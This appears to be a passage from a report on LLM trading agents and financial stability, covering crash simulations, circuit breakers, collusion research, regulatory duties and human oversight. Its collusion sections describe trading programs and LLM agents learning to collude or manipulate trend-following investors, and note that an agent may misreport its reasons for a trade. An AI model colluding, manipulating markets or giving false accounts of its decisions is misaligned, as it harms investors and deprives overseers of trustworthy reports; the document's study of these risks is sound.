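The band would have prevented the one-cent trades, but it doesn't stop a steadier fall, because the average falls too. If a share drops 1% a minute, its price is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 10% in ten minutes without reaching the band. Pauses in single securities can also create confusion. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, and dealers found it hard to price a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading.

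### What 400 similar agents do to a crash

Exchanges designed these pauses before LLM trading agents existed. Many agents now run on the same few models and read the same news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 published agent designs, audited the code of the seven with public code, and simulated a market with hundreds of agents.

None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the LLM. TradingAgents, the multi-role design mentioned earlier, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. None of the seven code releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model, so only the model's decisions limited losses. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

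These are research prototypes, and none of the releases can send an order until somebody connects it to a broker, which will have its own limits. The ratings also involve some judgement. When Wang and Saxena had an LLM repeat the assessment of the papers, its results differed from more than half of their individual ratings. The absence of hard limits in the code is better supported, because a separate text search of the code found no path for submitting orders and three audit runs gave mostly the same results.

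In one experiment, three AI models each held 300 shares and faced 108 market situations, three times each. All three usually sold the entire position when given an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation. Their reactions differed when the price fell without news. In those cases, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna never sold, while Google's gemini-3.5-flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was losing money.

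The simulated market has one share with a true value of $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying 733 a second. This happens when the price is about $9.20 below the true value (733 ÷ 80), a fall of about 9%, which is roughly the size of the 2010 crash.

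When 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek's model joined this market, the crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. With 800, it reached 23.7%. Adding 400 agents based on Google's model deepened it only to 10.8%, and agents based on OpenAI's didn't change it. The harm came from selling after a fall, which using a different model could prevent. When DeepSeek's agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash worsened to 35.9%.

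The false report was more dangerous because all three models reacted to it. On its own it lowered the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the average fall was about 9.6%. About 373 of them saw the report, and they sold 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. Dividing that rate by 80 gives a fall of only $5.80. The rest of the fall probably came from orders that happened to arrive together, since each share sold moves the price up to five times as much when the simulated market is volatile. In the same market, the price fell only 2.6% when a seller spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

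The researchers then tested three controls. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without querying the LLM. The second caps each agent's position and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall for 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's trading patterns.

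| Controls | False report | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking the news doesn't help when agents are reacting to prices, so a firm that relies on this control alone is still exposed to an ordinary crash. The freeze works against all three shocks but also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times on average and Google's 2.4 times. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, that is about 4 false stops for DeepSeek's agents and 16 for Google's. A looser setting cut the hourly rates to 0.2 and 1.5, respectively, and still prevented most of the harm.

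Limit Up-Limit Down didn't pause trading in any of the 300 runs with the false report. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, it paused trading twice per run, but 400 agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

### Why stopping helps and selling doesn't

When Wang and Saxena gave agents a stop-loss that sold their position after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks grew into price collapses of more than 50%.

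Each agent's sale lowers the price for the others, which pushes more of them past their own 3% limits. In the most extreme case, all 400 agents sell their combined 120,000 shares in the same second. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004 in this model, so the price falls by at least $48. The automatic freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. An agent that stops trading sells nothing, so it can't push any other agent past its limit.

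This seems to conflict with Barton and colleagues' finding that attaching protective orders to each position improved their agents' results. But those agents mostly traded with pretend money, so their sales couldn't move the price. A stop-loss that helps one investor can harm the market when hundreds of investors have the same one.

The collapse is surely exaggerated, since price bands would interrupt such a steep fall in a real US share. Stopping is also risky, because the investor still owns shares that may keep falling. In a test of this risk, true bad news cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled close to the new value. That result depends on the owners being able to wait.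 If they bought with borrowed money, the lender or exchange may sell their shares anyway.

These agent counts all depend on how deep the market is. In the main simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which the researchers compare to the behavior of a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents, about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, were enough for the false report to cause a crash of at least 5% in every run. If the same scaling held in a market 100 times deeper, which is probably closer to the market for a very large company's stock, a crash would need about 30,000 agents. Each would have to hold $30,000 of that one stock, and many retail accounts are smaller.

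The agents also have to sell at nearly the same time. When each one acted on its own schedule of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the false report in only 13% of runs, although 600 agents still caused one in 97%. Real agents have acted together, but more slowly. For example, many of the DX laboratory's vaults bought the same token within an hour.

### When similar agents make prices better

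Agents that think alike can push prices away from sensible values, as similar funds did in August 2007. They can also correct a price faster, if they all rightly see that a share is too cheap and buy it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations.

The researchers first gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what remained. The remaining trading was more alike for pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

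Averaging over more models can't remove the part their leftovers share. In the experiment, this shared part made up 0.010 of a variance of 0.021, an average correlation of about 0.48. By the earlier formula for crowds of forecasters, no number of such models is worth more than about two independent ones. The result comes from only seven models. They form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations.

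The researchers then simulated a market in which the true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents saw a fairly accurate estimate of that value. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more agents, and closest with the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value. The average error was about $1.33 with only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the market and about $2.10 with only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

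In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high, and each additional agent now made prices less accurate. With only LLM agents in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

This was a harsh test, because the comments all agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. In real markets, some traders would have other information and could profit by taking the opposite side. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The market test used only three models, too few to show that more capable models cause larger errors. Still, it shows that the same agents can steady or disrupt a market, depending on what they read. Supervisors who measure agents' similarity therefore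 also need to know which sources the agents share.

Wang and Saxena's simulation suggests that using several suppliers helps only if their models behave differently in the situation that matters. Mixing the three models reduced the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because OpenAI's model didn't sell when prices fell. Mixing them didn't change how often 400 agents crashed the market after the false report, because all three models sold in response.

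### Programs that learn to collude

Programs can also learn to compete less with one another, even if nobody tells them to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high and punish any program that undercut the others. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, extended the idea to trading.

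In one model, a few speculators know more about a share's value than everyone else. They trade repeatedly with uninformed investors and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each speculator is a reinforcement-learning program whose only inputs are prices and its own results.

In a simplified example, two speculators know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and everyone pays the final price.

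| | First buys | Second buys | Price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $10.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $10.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| First breaks ranks | 3,750 | 2,500 | $10.63 | $1,406 | $938 |

Both traders earn more if they hold back, but either could earn an extra $156 by trading more aggressively in one round. If the other then competes fully for two rounds, the first loses $139 in each, which is more in total than it gained. Programs can learn this pattern by trial and error. The price is then less accurate for other investors, because it moves only halfway to the true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

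One program can punish the other for breaking ranks only if it can detect that this has happened. In this example, breaking ranks raises the price by 12.5 cents. If other people's orders often move the price by 50 cents, the second program can't determine whether the first has broken ranks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collusion through punishment arises only when price efficiency and information asymmetry (how much more the speculators know than others) are not too high.

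The other route to collusion, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", works even in efficient markets. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a large order will earn $1,400 on average and a small one $1,250. It places a large order and loses $2,000 through bad luck. The program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, so its estimate for a large order falls to $1,060. It then switches to small orders and never corrects the estimate. The smart order router described earlier can get stuck in the same way. If all the speculators learn this way, they all trade too cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

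Real markets may not meet these conditions. The model has a fixed group of speculators, but in a real market a newcomer could trade on the same information and take the extra profit. The programs also need a great many rounds to learn, in a market whose rules don't change. Few firms would let a program experiment that long with real money, but they can train programs in simulators, where rounds cost little. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that LLM agents quickly settled on high prices without such training, although they were pricing products, not trading shares. Collusion in trading seems most plausible in small markets where a few firms with similar programs meet every day. So far nobody seems to have shown it in a real financial market.

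In 2026 Dou and Goldstein turned to programs that can plan several steps ahead instead of learning only from past results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

The underlying idea dates from a 1990 paper by J. Bradford De Long and colleagues. Suppose speculators buy early and push a share from $10.00 to $10.10. Investors who follow trends then buy and push it to $10.40, and the speculators sell to them. When the price drops back, the trend followers take the loss. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning programs on crypto venues that set prices by formula. Planning could remove one obstacle to collusion, since a program that can predict how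 others will react needs less trial and error. But it has to predict those reactions correctly, and trend followers who keep losing may change their strategy or run out of money.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech that trading agents could collude or make volatility worse, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but that herding could become one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

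The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

One of these efforts, Project Logos, started in June 2026. The Bank runs it with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The fixed-rule managers are a useful comparison because the losses of 2007 and 2010 show that ordinary programs can also act together. The project had published no results when it launched. Because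 its agents choose portfolios, it may reveal little about what happens in the first minutes of a crash.

That month, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech to other central bankers, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If AI agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. She asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need a safeguard that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

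In November, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's discussion of AI that month dealt mainly with cyberattacks, dependence on shared suppliers, and agents that act against their users' intentions. The committee also noted that agents at different firms reacting to similar information could cause trouble even if each worked as intended, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

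The Bank's tone changed more than its assessment of the current situation. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considered the use of AI agents limited in the most important financial functions. In a Bank and FCA survey published in October 2026, 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how many agents trade. Hall's statements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent, because one was about the risk at the time and the other about what agents could do.

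A market-wide halt for faulty AI is only an idea, and it would be hard to design. A halt triggered by price moves would stop everyone, including people who want to buy, and could miss a fall spread over several minutes. The US price bands missed such a fall in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A halt for one faulty model would be more precise, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from it, and a firm may combine several models in one program. Halting the model could also make a crash worse if it supplied many of the market's buy orders.

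## Who answers for an automated trade, and what do the rules require?

Rules on automated trading mostly apply to firms, whatever kind of program they run. In the US, the main duties fall on the broker whose connection carries an order to the exchange. In the EU and the UK, they fall on the firm that runs the algorithm, and often on its broker too. Someone who writes a model, sells it or connects it to a personal account usually has few or no duties under these rules, but the general bans on fraud and market manipulation still apply.

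### The broker's duty in the United States

The SEC penalised Knight Capital under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their connection.

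Such a broker has to set a credit or capital limit in advance for each customer and block orders that would exceed it. It also has to block orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a hedge fund can't loosen its broker's limits even if the fund has better software. A narrow exception lets a broker hand some legal compliance checks to a customer that is itself a broker, but only if the customer is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

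Each year the broker's chief executive has to certify that the controls comply, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for that certificate. FINRA also requires brokers to have written supervisory procedures. A broker's employees have to register with FINRA if they design, develop or significantly modify a trading algorithm, but engineers who do the same work at a hedge fund or an AI company do not.

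The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to firms with market access, which mainly means members of an exchange or subscribers to an alternative trading system. A retail broker that is neither and passes every order to another firm has no market access of its own, so the duty falls on the other firm. That firm's customer is the broker, so the credit limit it sets probably covers all the broker's orders together rather than each person's account.

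The rule does not cover futures. In 2020 the CFTC dropped a plan to regulate algorithmic futures traders directly and instead adopted general principles for the exchanges.

### The algorithm's owner in the EU and the UK

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, regulates algorithmic trading, and a technical standard called RTS 6 contains the details. The UK kept both when it left the EU. A firm must test its algorithms before using them and after any material change. It needs hard limits on the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, produced each order, and it must assess its compliance with the whole standard once a year.

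A broker that gives clients direct electronic access lets them send orders to a venue under the broker's trading code, and it must run its own checks on those orders. According to ESMA, the broker's checks must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change their settings. If the client is an authorised investment firm, the client and the broker are both responsible for compliance; otherwise, only the broker is.

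RTS 6 doesn't apply to firms that trade only by hand, although supervisors still expect them to have some protection against mistaken orders. It usually doesn't apply to fund managers either, unless they are members of a trading venue.

| | US Market Access Rule | RTS 6 (EU and UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Broker that is a member of an exchange | Applies to its own and its customers' orders | Applies if it trades by algorithm or gives clients direct access |
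| Trading firm that is a member of an exchange | Applies | Applies if it trades by algorithm |
| Fund that trades through a broker | Doesn't apply to the fund | Usually doesn't apply to the fund |
| Retail customer with a trading program | Doesn't apply to the customer | Normally doesn't apply to the customer |
| Company that sells a model or an AI agent | Doesn't apply to the seller | Doesn't apply to the seller |

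ESMA says an investment firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. The firm's contract with the supplier should let it review test records and stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. An EU firm is still responsible for everything if the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there.

These expectations come from a supervisory briefing, which doesn't bind anyone. It is meant to make national supervisors, who have differed even on what counts as one strategy, apply the law in the same way. Some firms treat trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Either choice makes it harder to find out which program disrupted a market.

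### What supervisors found

The FCA compared ten trading firms' self-assessments with RTS 6. Most had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some had skipped parts of the standard, such as IT outsourcing and training for compliance staff. Firms using algorithms bought from a supplier relied on that supplier's simulation tests. Some firms considered market abuse mainly when monitoring completed trades, rather than when testing new algorithms. Sometimes a few people had to investigate a very large number of alerts.

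The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also asked two of them for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has fixed a problem or will fix it (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). That could mean the other problems were minor, but it is hard to tell because the FCA published no results for individual firms.

A self-assessment is reliable only if the firm understands its own systems, and Knight had also concluded that its controls met the rule. Still, it gives a supervisor a document to challenge. In April 2026 the AFM announced that it would request these reports from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter, and that it expected firms to have a concrete understanding of the risks of AI and machine learning.

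Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA works from existing duties. Supervisors should check how a firm's annual self-assessment deals with AI. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm can do this for a small forecasting model by showing which inputs matter, but it is much harder for an LLM agent because the agent's own explanation of a trade may be false.

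The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to a list of high-risk uses that doesn't include algorithmic trading, though the EU reviews the list every year. People who deal directly with an AI trading system may still have to be told that it is an AI.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report also warned that an AI agent's many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace, and suggested that brokers track agents' actions and restrict what they can do. These suggestions concern brokers' own use of AI, so they offer little guidance on a customer's own agent. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also consulted on AI practices in 2026, but its recommendations bind firms only if national authorities adopt them.

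### US bank guidance on models leaves out generative AI

Bank regulators also have expectations for any model a bank relies on, including risk models. In the US, these dated from April 2011, so they were already in place when JPMorgan halved its reported VaR by changing its model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced them.

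The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. If a bank needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely in the meantime. JPMorgan did close to the opposite when it let a model with known problems loosen a trading desk's limit.

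The guidance isn't enforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving" in a footnote, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still covers these tools. The regulators planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

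One of them, the OCC, which supervises national banks, has since gone further with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in risk management, market activities and other everyday business, with sections on human control, vendors, testing and extensions to model risk management. The framework doesn't apply to hedge funds or independent brokers, because the OCC doesn't examine them.

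### A fund that trades an anonymous contributor's model

If a fund buys 100,000 shares because contributors it knows only by their usernames ranked the company highly, the fund's manager answers to its investors. US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interest and must have written compliance policies. The SEC brought its cases against AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma under these duties, and a manager is unlikely to escape them by showing that an outsider wrote the model. The broker is separately responsible for letting the order into the market, but it only checks the order and doesn't need to know where the idea came from.

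The contributor owes the investors very little, and on Numerai even a lost stake doesn't go to them. But contributors must obey the law on inside information, which matters more now that Numerai's newest dataset shows real share identifiers. A contributor with inside knowledge of a takeover could rank the target highly, and the fund might buy the shares without its manager knowing why. The temptation is probably weak, since one good ranking among thousands barely changes a contributor's score. But US advisers must have policies to prevent the misuse of inside information, and a manager can't question a contributor whose identity it doesn't know. The manager could still look for contributors who are unusually accurate just before big announcements.

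The manager can inspect the submitted numbers, their past scores and their effect on the portfolio, and can drop a contributor at any time. On a platform like Numerai, the manager can't inspect the contributor's code or outside data. A platform like Quantopian runs the code on its own servers, so its promise not to read the code is a business decision that it could change in the contract.

ESMA counts a model as part of algorithmic trading if it influences an algorithm's decisions, even if it sends no orders itself. A strict reading would require an EU investment firm that uses crowd-sourced models to test and explain thousands of models it can't see. A more workable reading would treat the submissions as data and the program that combines them as the algorithm. The firm could then test how that program responds when submissions are missing, extreme or deliberately misleading. It isn't clear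 which reading a supervisor would accept.

The rules for copy trading are more settled, at least in the EU. Regulators there generally treat a service that copies trades automatically as portfolio management. The platform then needs a portfolio management licence and has to check whether the service suits each customer, even though the customer chose which trader to copy.

### A retail customer's agent

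Suppose a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, and the agent reads a fake headline and buys 99 shares at $10.02. The order is small, the price is normal and the account has enough cash, so the order would pass every check the Market Access Rule requires. The customer therefore bears any loss unless someone else broke a separate duty.

The broker must still seek the best available execution, keep records and supervise its business, whoever or whatever chose the trade. Regulation Best Interest also requires it to act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. If the customer's own agent picked the share, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument is weaker for an agent inside the broker's own app, particularly if the broker chose which models to offer and wrote instructions that the customer doesn't see.

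The AI company may have no duties under securities law. It could have to register as an investment adviser if its agent gives personal investment advice for pay, but this is less clear for a general-purpose assistant that sometimes discusses shares. The AFM describes a similar gap in Europe, where the rules on personal advice apply to authorised firms and the rules on published recommendations are written for an identifiable person who can explain the analysis.

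Each party can see only part of what happened.

| Party | Can inspect | Usually can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The instructions, the trades and the agent's stated reasons | How the model works and what its developer trained it on |
| Broker | The orders, the account and the agent's requests for data | The instructions and the news the agent read, if it runs elsewhere |
| AI company | The model, and perhaps the text that passed through its servers | The customer's other accounts and general finances |

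In the fake-headline example, the broker would see an ordinary purchase, and the customer might see a plausible reason for it. The headline may appear only in the AI company's logs, which the company might not keep or agree to hand over.

Agents could also break the law without being told to. In the US, a case for fraud or manipulation generally requires showing intent, or at least recklessness. If an agent learns on its own to get better prices by placing and cancelling large orders, the customer may not have intended any manipulation, and prosecutors can't charge a program. EU law puts more weight on the effect, so an order that sends a misleading signal can count as manipulation regardless of the sender's intent. A customer who ignores repeated warnings from the broker would risk liability under either system.

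These questions are becoming more pressing as agents move beyond shares. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Robinhood added options soon after launching agentic trading in May. Clear answers may take years, because US brokers' contracts usually send customers' disputes to arbitration, where a decision in one case doesn't bind the next.

### A manager who relies on a vendor's risk model

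In the third case, a fund manager's risk platform shows that a portfolio is within its limits, but the platform's vendor has made a mistake and the fund loses far more than expected. The manager again answers to the investors and may have a claim against the vendor, but vendors' contracts often limit how much they have to pay.

US law requires mutual funds that use more than a small amount of derivatives to keep their value at risk (VaR) below a limit. Usually, a fund's VaR can't exceed twice that of a comparison portfolio, such as an index, over 20 trading days at 99% confidence. A fund with a faulty model can therefore break the limit without knowing it. These funds must also compare their VaR with actual results at least once a week, which would eventually expose a large error, but a moderate one could go unnoticed for much longer.

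Vendors often keep their methods secret. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank using a vendor's model may not receive the code, data or methodology that it would have for its own. It still recommends that the bank understand the model's design and data, have someone validate it, and keep checking its results. A small fund manager isn't subject to this guidance and may have nobody who could do the work.

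Even so, a manager can learn a lot about a platform without seeing its code. It can submit simple test portfolios whose risk the manager can calculate by hand, such as the 100 oil companies in the AXA Rosenberg example, and check whether the platform has the right maturity date and price for a bond. It can also ask for notice of every change to the model, with old and new results side by side. The contract has to guarantee this notice, because the manager can't detect every change from the outputs.

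An EU investment firm also remains responsible when it outsources the people who manage risk. ESMA expects it to keep a designated internal function that helps set the pre-trade limits from a risk perspective, and would consider it in breach of MiFID II if it didn't.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended the existing approach in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), arguing that AI does not need an entirely new set of rules. He said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and must tell investors how they use them, and that rules specifying particular models would soon be out of date. He pointed to the electronic trading systems of the 1990s, which the SEC handled case by case before giving them their own framework.

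Knight's case supports part of this. The Market Access Rule doesn't mention reused flags or abandoned code, yet it covered a failure caused by both. A rule that listed the dangerous technologies of 2010 would probably not have covered it.

On 23 June, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent SEC Chair Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about AI agents in retail accounts. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs. They also asked whether the SEC had studied herding among similar agents and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

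They asked for answers by 31 July. A blogger who looked for a public reply had found none by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026), and none seems to have appeared since. Atkins's speech came before the letter and doesn't settle the hardest question, which is who deployed an outside agent that a customer connects. The broker can say the customer did, while the customer may reasonably think the broker or the AI company did.

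The letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. That proposal would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use with investors, such as an app that encourages frequent trading because the broker profits from it. Critics said its definition of technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Reviving it would help if an agent favoured its provider's products, but not if an agent traded on a fake headline, because that involves no conflict of interest.

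Much of the gap has little to do with AI. A customer who writes a simple trading program at home is also outside the Market Access Rule, and the broker can't see that program's code either. The safeguards in the letter, such as limits on order size and on the money in the account, would work the same way for AI and simple programs. Congress or the SEC could require them for any account that trades automatically, without defining AI.

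The existing rules are harder to apply to herding, because they mostly cover one firm or one order at a time. A broker could comply with all of them while thousands of its customers' agents sell the same share in the same few minutes. The AFM wants supervisors to look at how models interact, as well as at each strategy separately. It also suggests that the EU's ban on market manipulation may need to be reinterpreted so that it clearly covers people who plant false data for trading models to read.

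US bank regulators have already made an exception to neutrality by leaving generative AI out of their model guidance. Pressure for more specific rules is probably growing, since banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks by October (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

The AFM's proposal could fit either approach. Every agent that can place, change, route or cancel orders would have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agent created by another agent would inherit its creator's regulatory status. For an agent in a retail account, the obvious sponsor is the account holder, whom the broker has already identified but who is the person least able to test the agent. If the broker were the sponsor, it would have a strong reason to set tight limits, but it might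 also refuse to accept outside agents at all.

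## What can a human overseer see, decide and stop in time?

Someone who watches trading programs can limit a loss only after noticing it, deciding what to do and doing it. By then the firm has lost roughly

loss rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a faulty program loses $10 million a minute, about as fast as Knight Capital's router did. If the desk takes three minutes to notice, two to decide and one to act, the firm loses $60 million. An automatic alert within five seconds, which EU rules require, cuts the response to just over three minutes, but the firm still loses about $31 million. If it can bear a loss of only $5 million, it has 30 seconds to notice, decide and act. These figures are approximate, because a faulty program often builds up a position, and a bigger position loses more when the price moves against it.

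### Who can stop what

The time an overseer has to stop the losses is the loss the firm can bear divided by the rate of loss. The following cases are invented and assume a firm that can bear a loss of $5 million.

| Problem | Loss rate | Time until the loss reaches $5 million | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router sends unwanted orders | $10 million a minute | 30 seconds | An automatic block |
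| An $80 million position falls 1% a minute | $800,000 a minute | 6¼ minutes | An automatic block, or a very well-prepared person |
| A program quotes slightly wrong prices | $50,000 a minute | 100 minutes | The trader or risk manager on duty |
| A program pays the spread needlessly | $600,000 a day | 8 trading days | The desk or the risk manager |
| A forecast has stopped working | $20,000 a day | 250 trading days | A committee |

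A desk that always responded in six minutes could deal with the falling position with 15 seconds to spare. But if it takes 15 minutes one time in 20, because somebody is at lunch or two alarms go off together, the firm should plan for 15. With a 15-minute response, people can protect the $5 million only if losses are slower than about $333,000 a minute.

Hard limits give people more time. Once a limit stops a position from growing, the remaining loss depends on how fast prices move, so people usually have minutes to respond instead of seconds. A firm therefore needs automatic limits even if it has excellent staff.

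A change to a risk limit is a decision for a committee, because it can usually wait a day or two and its effects can last for months.

A retail customer who runs a trading agent overnight may take about eight hours to respond to a problem. If the customer can bear a loss of $1,000, they can be relied on to stop the agent in time only if it loses less than about $2 a minute. With a leveraged position of $50,000, a 2% price move against the customer loses the whole $1,000.

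### How well people watch machines

People check less carefully when a machine is also checking, which researchers call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, and some of them had an automated aid that warned of most problems. When the aid missed a problem, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who faced the same problems without the aid.

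The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. At Citigroup, the easy option was to override hundreds of warnings with one button. A safer screen would make stopping an order easier than letting it through.

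Many such experiments use people with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, including all four that found no bias.

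The closest evidence from finance is mixed. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 experienced bankers in Germany to judge ten personal loans each, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers made the final recommendation on each loan and earned money for correct ones. After they saw the estimate, 70% of their 270 recommendations matched what the AI would have recommended, so they weren't just copying it. But their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that chance could easily explain, so their changes didn't measurably improve on the AI's advice.

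*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed 500 real past transactions under each set of conditions and could approve a payment, decline it or send it to a senior colleague.

| | Transaction data only | With the model's fraud score |
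|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
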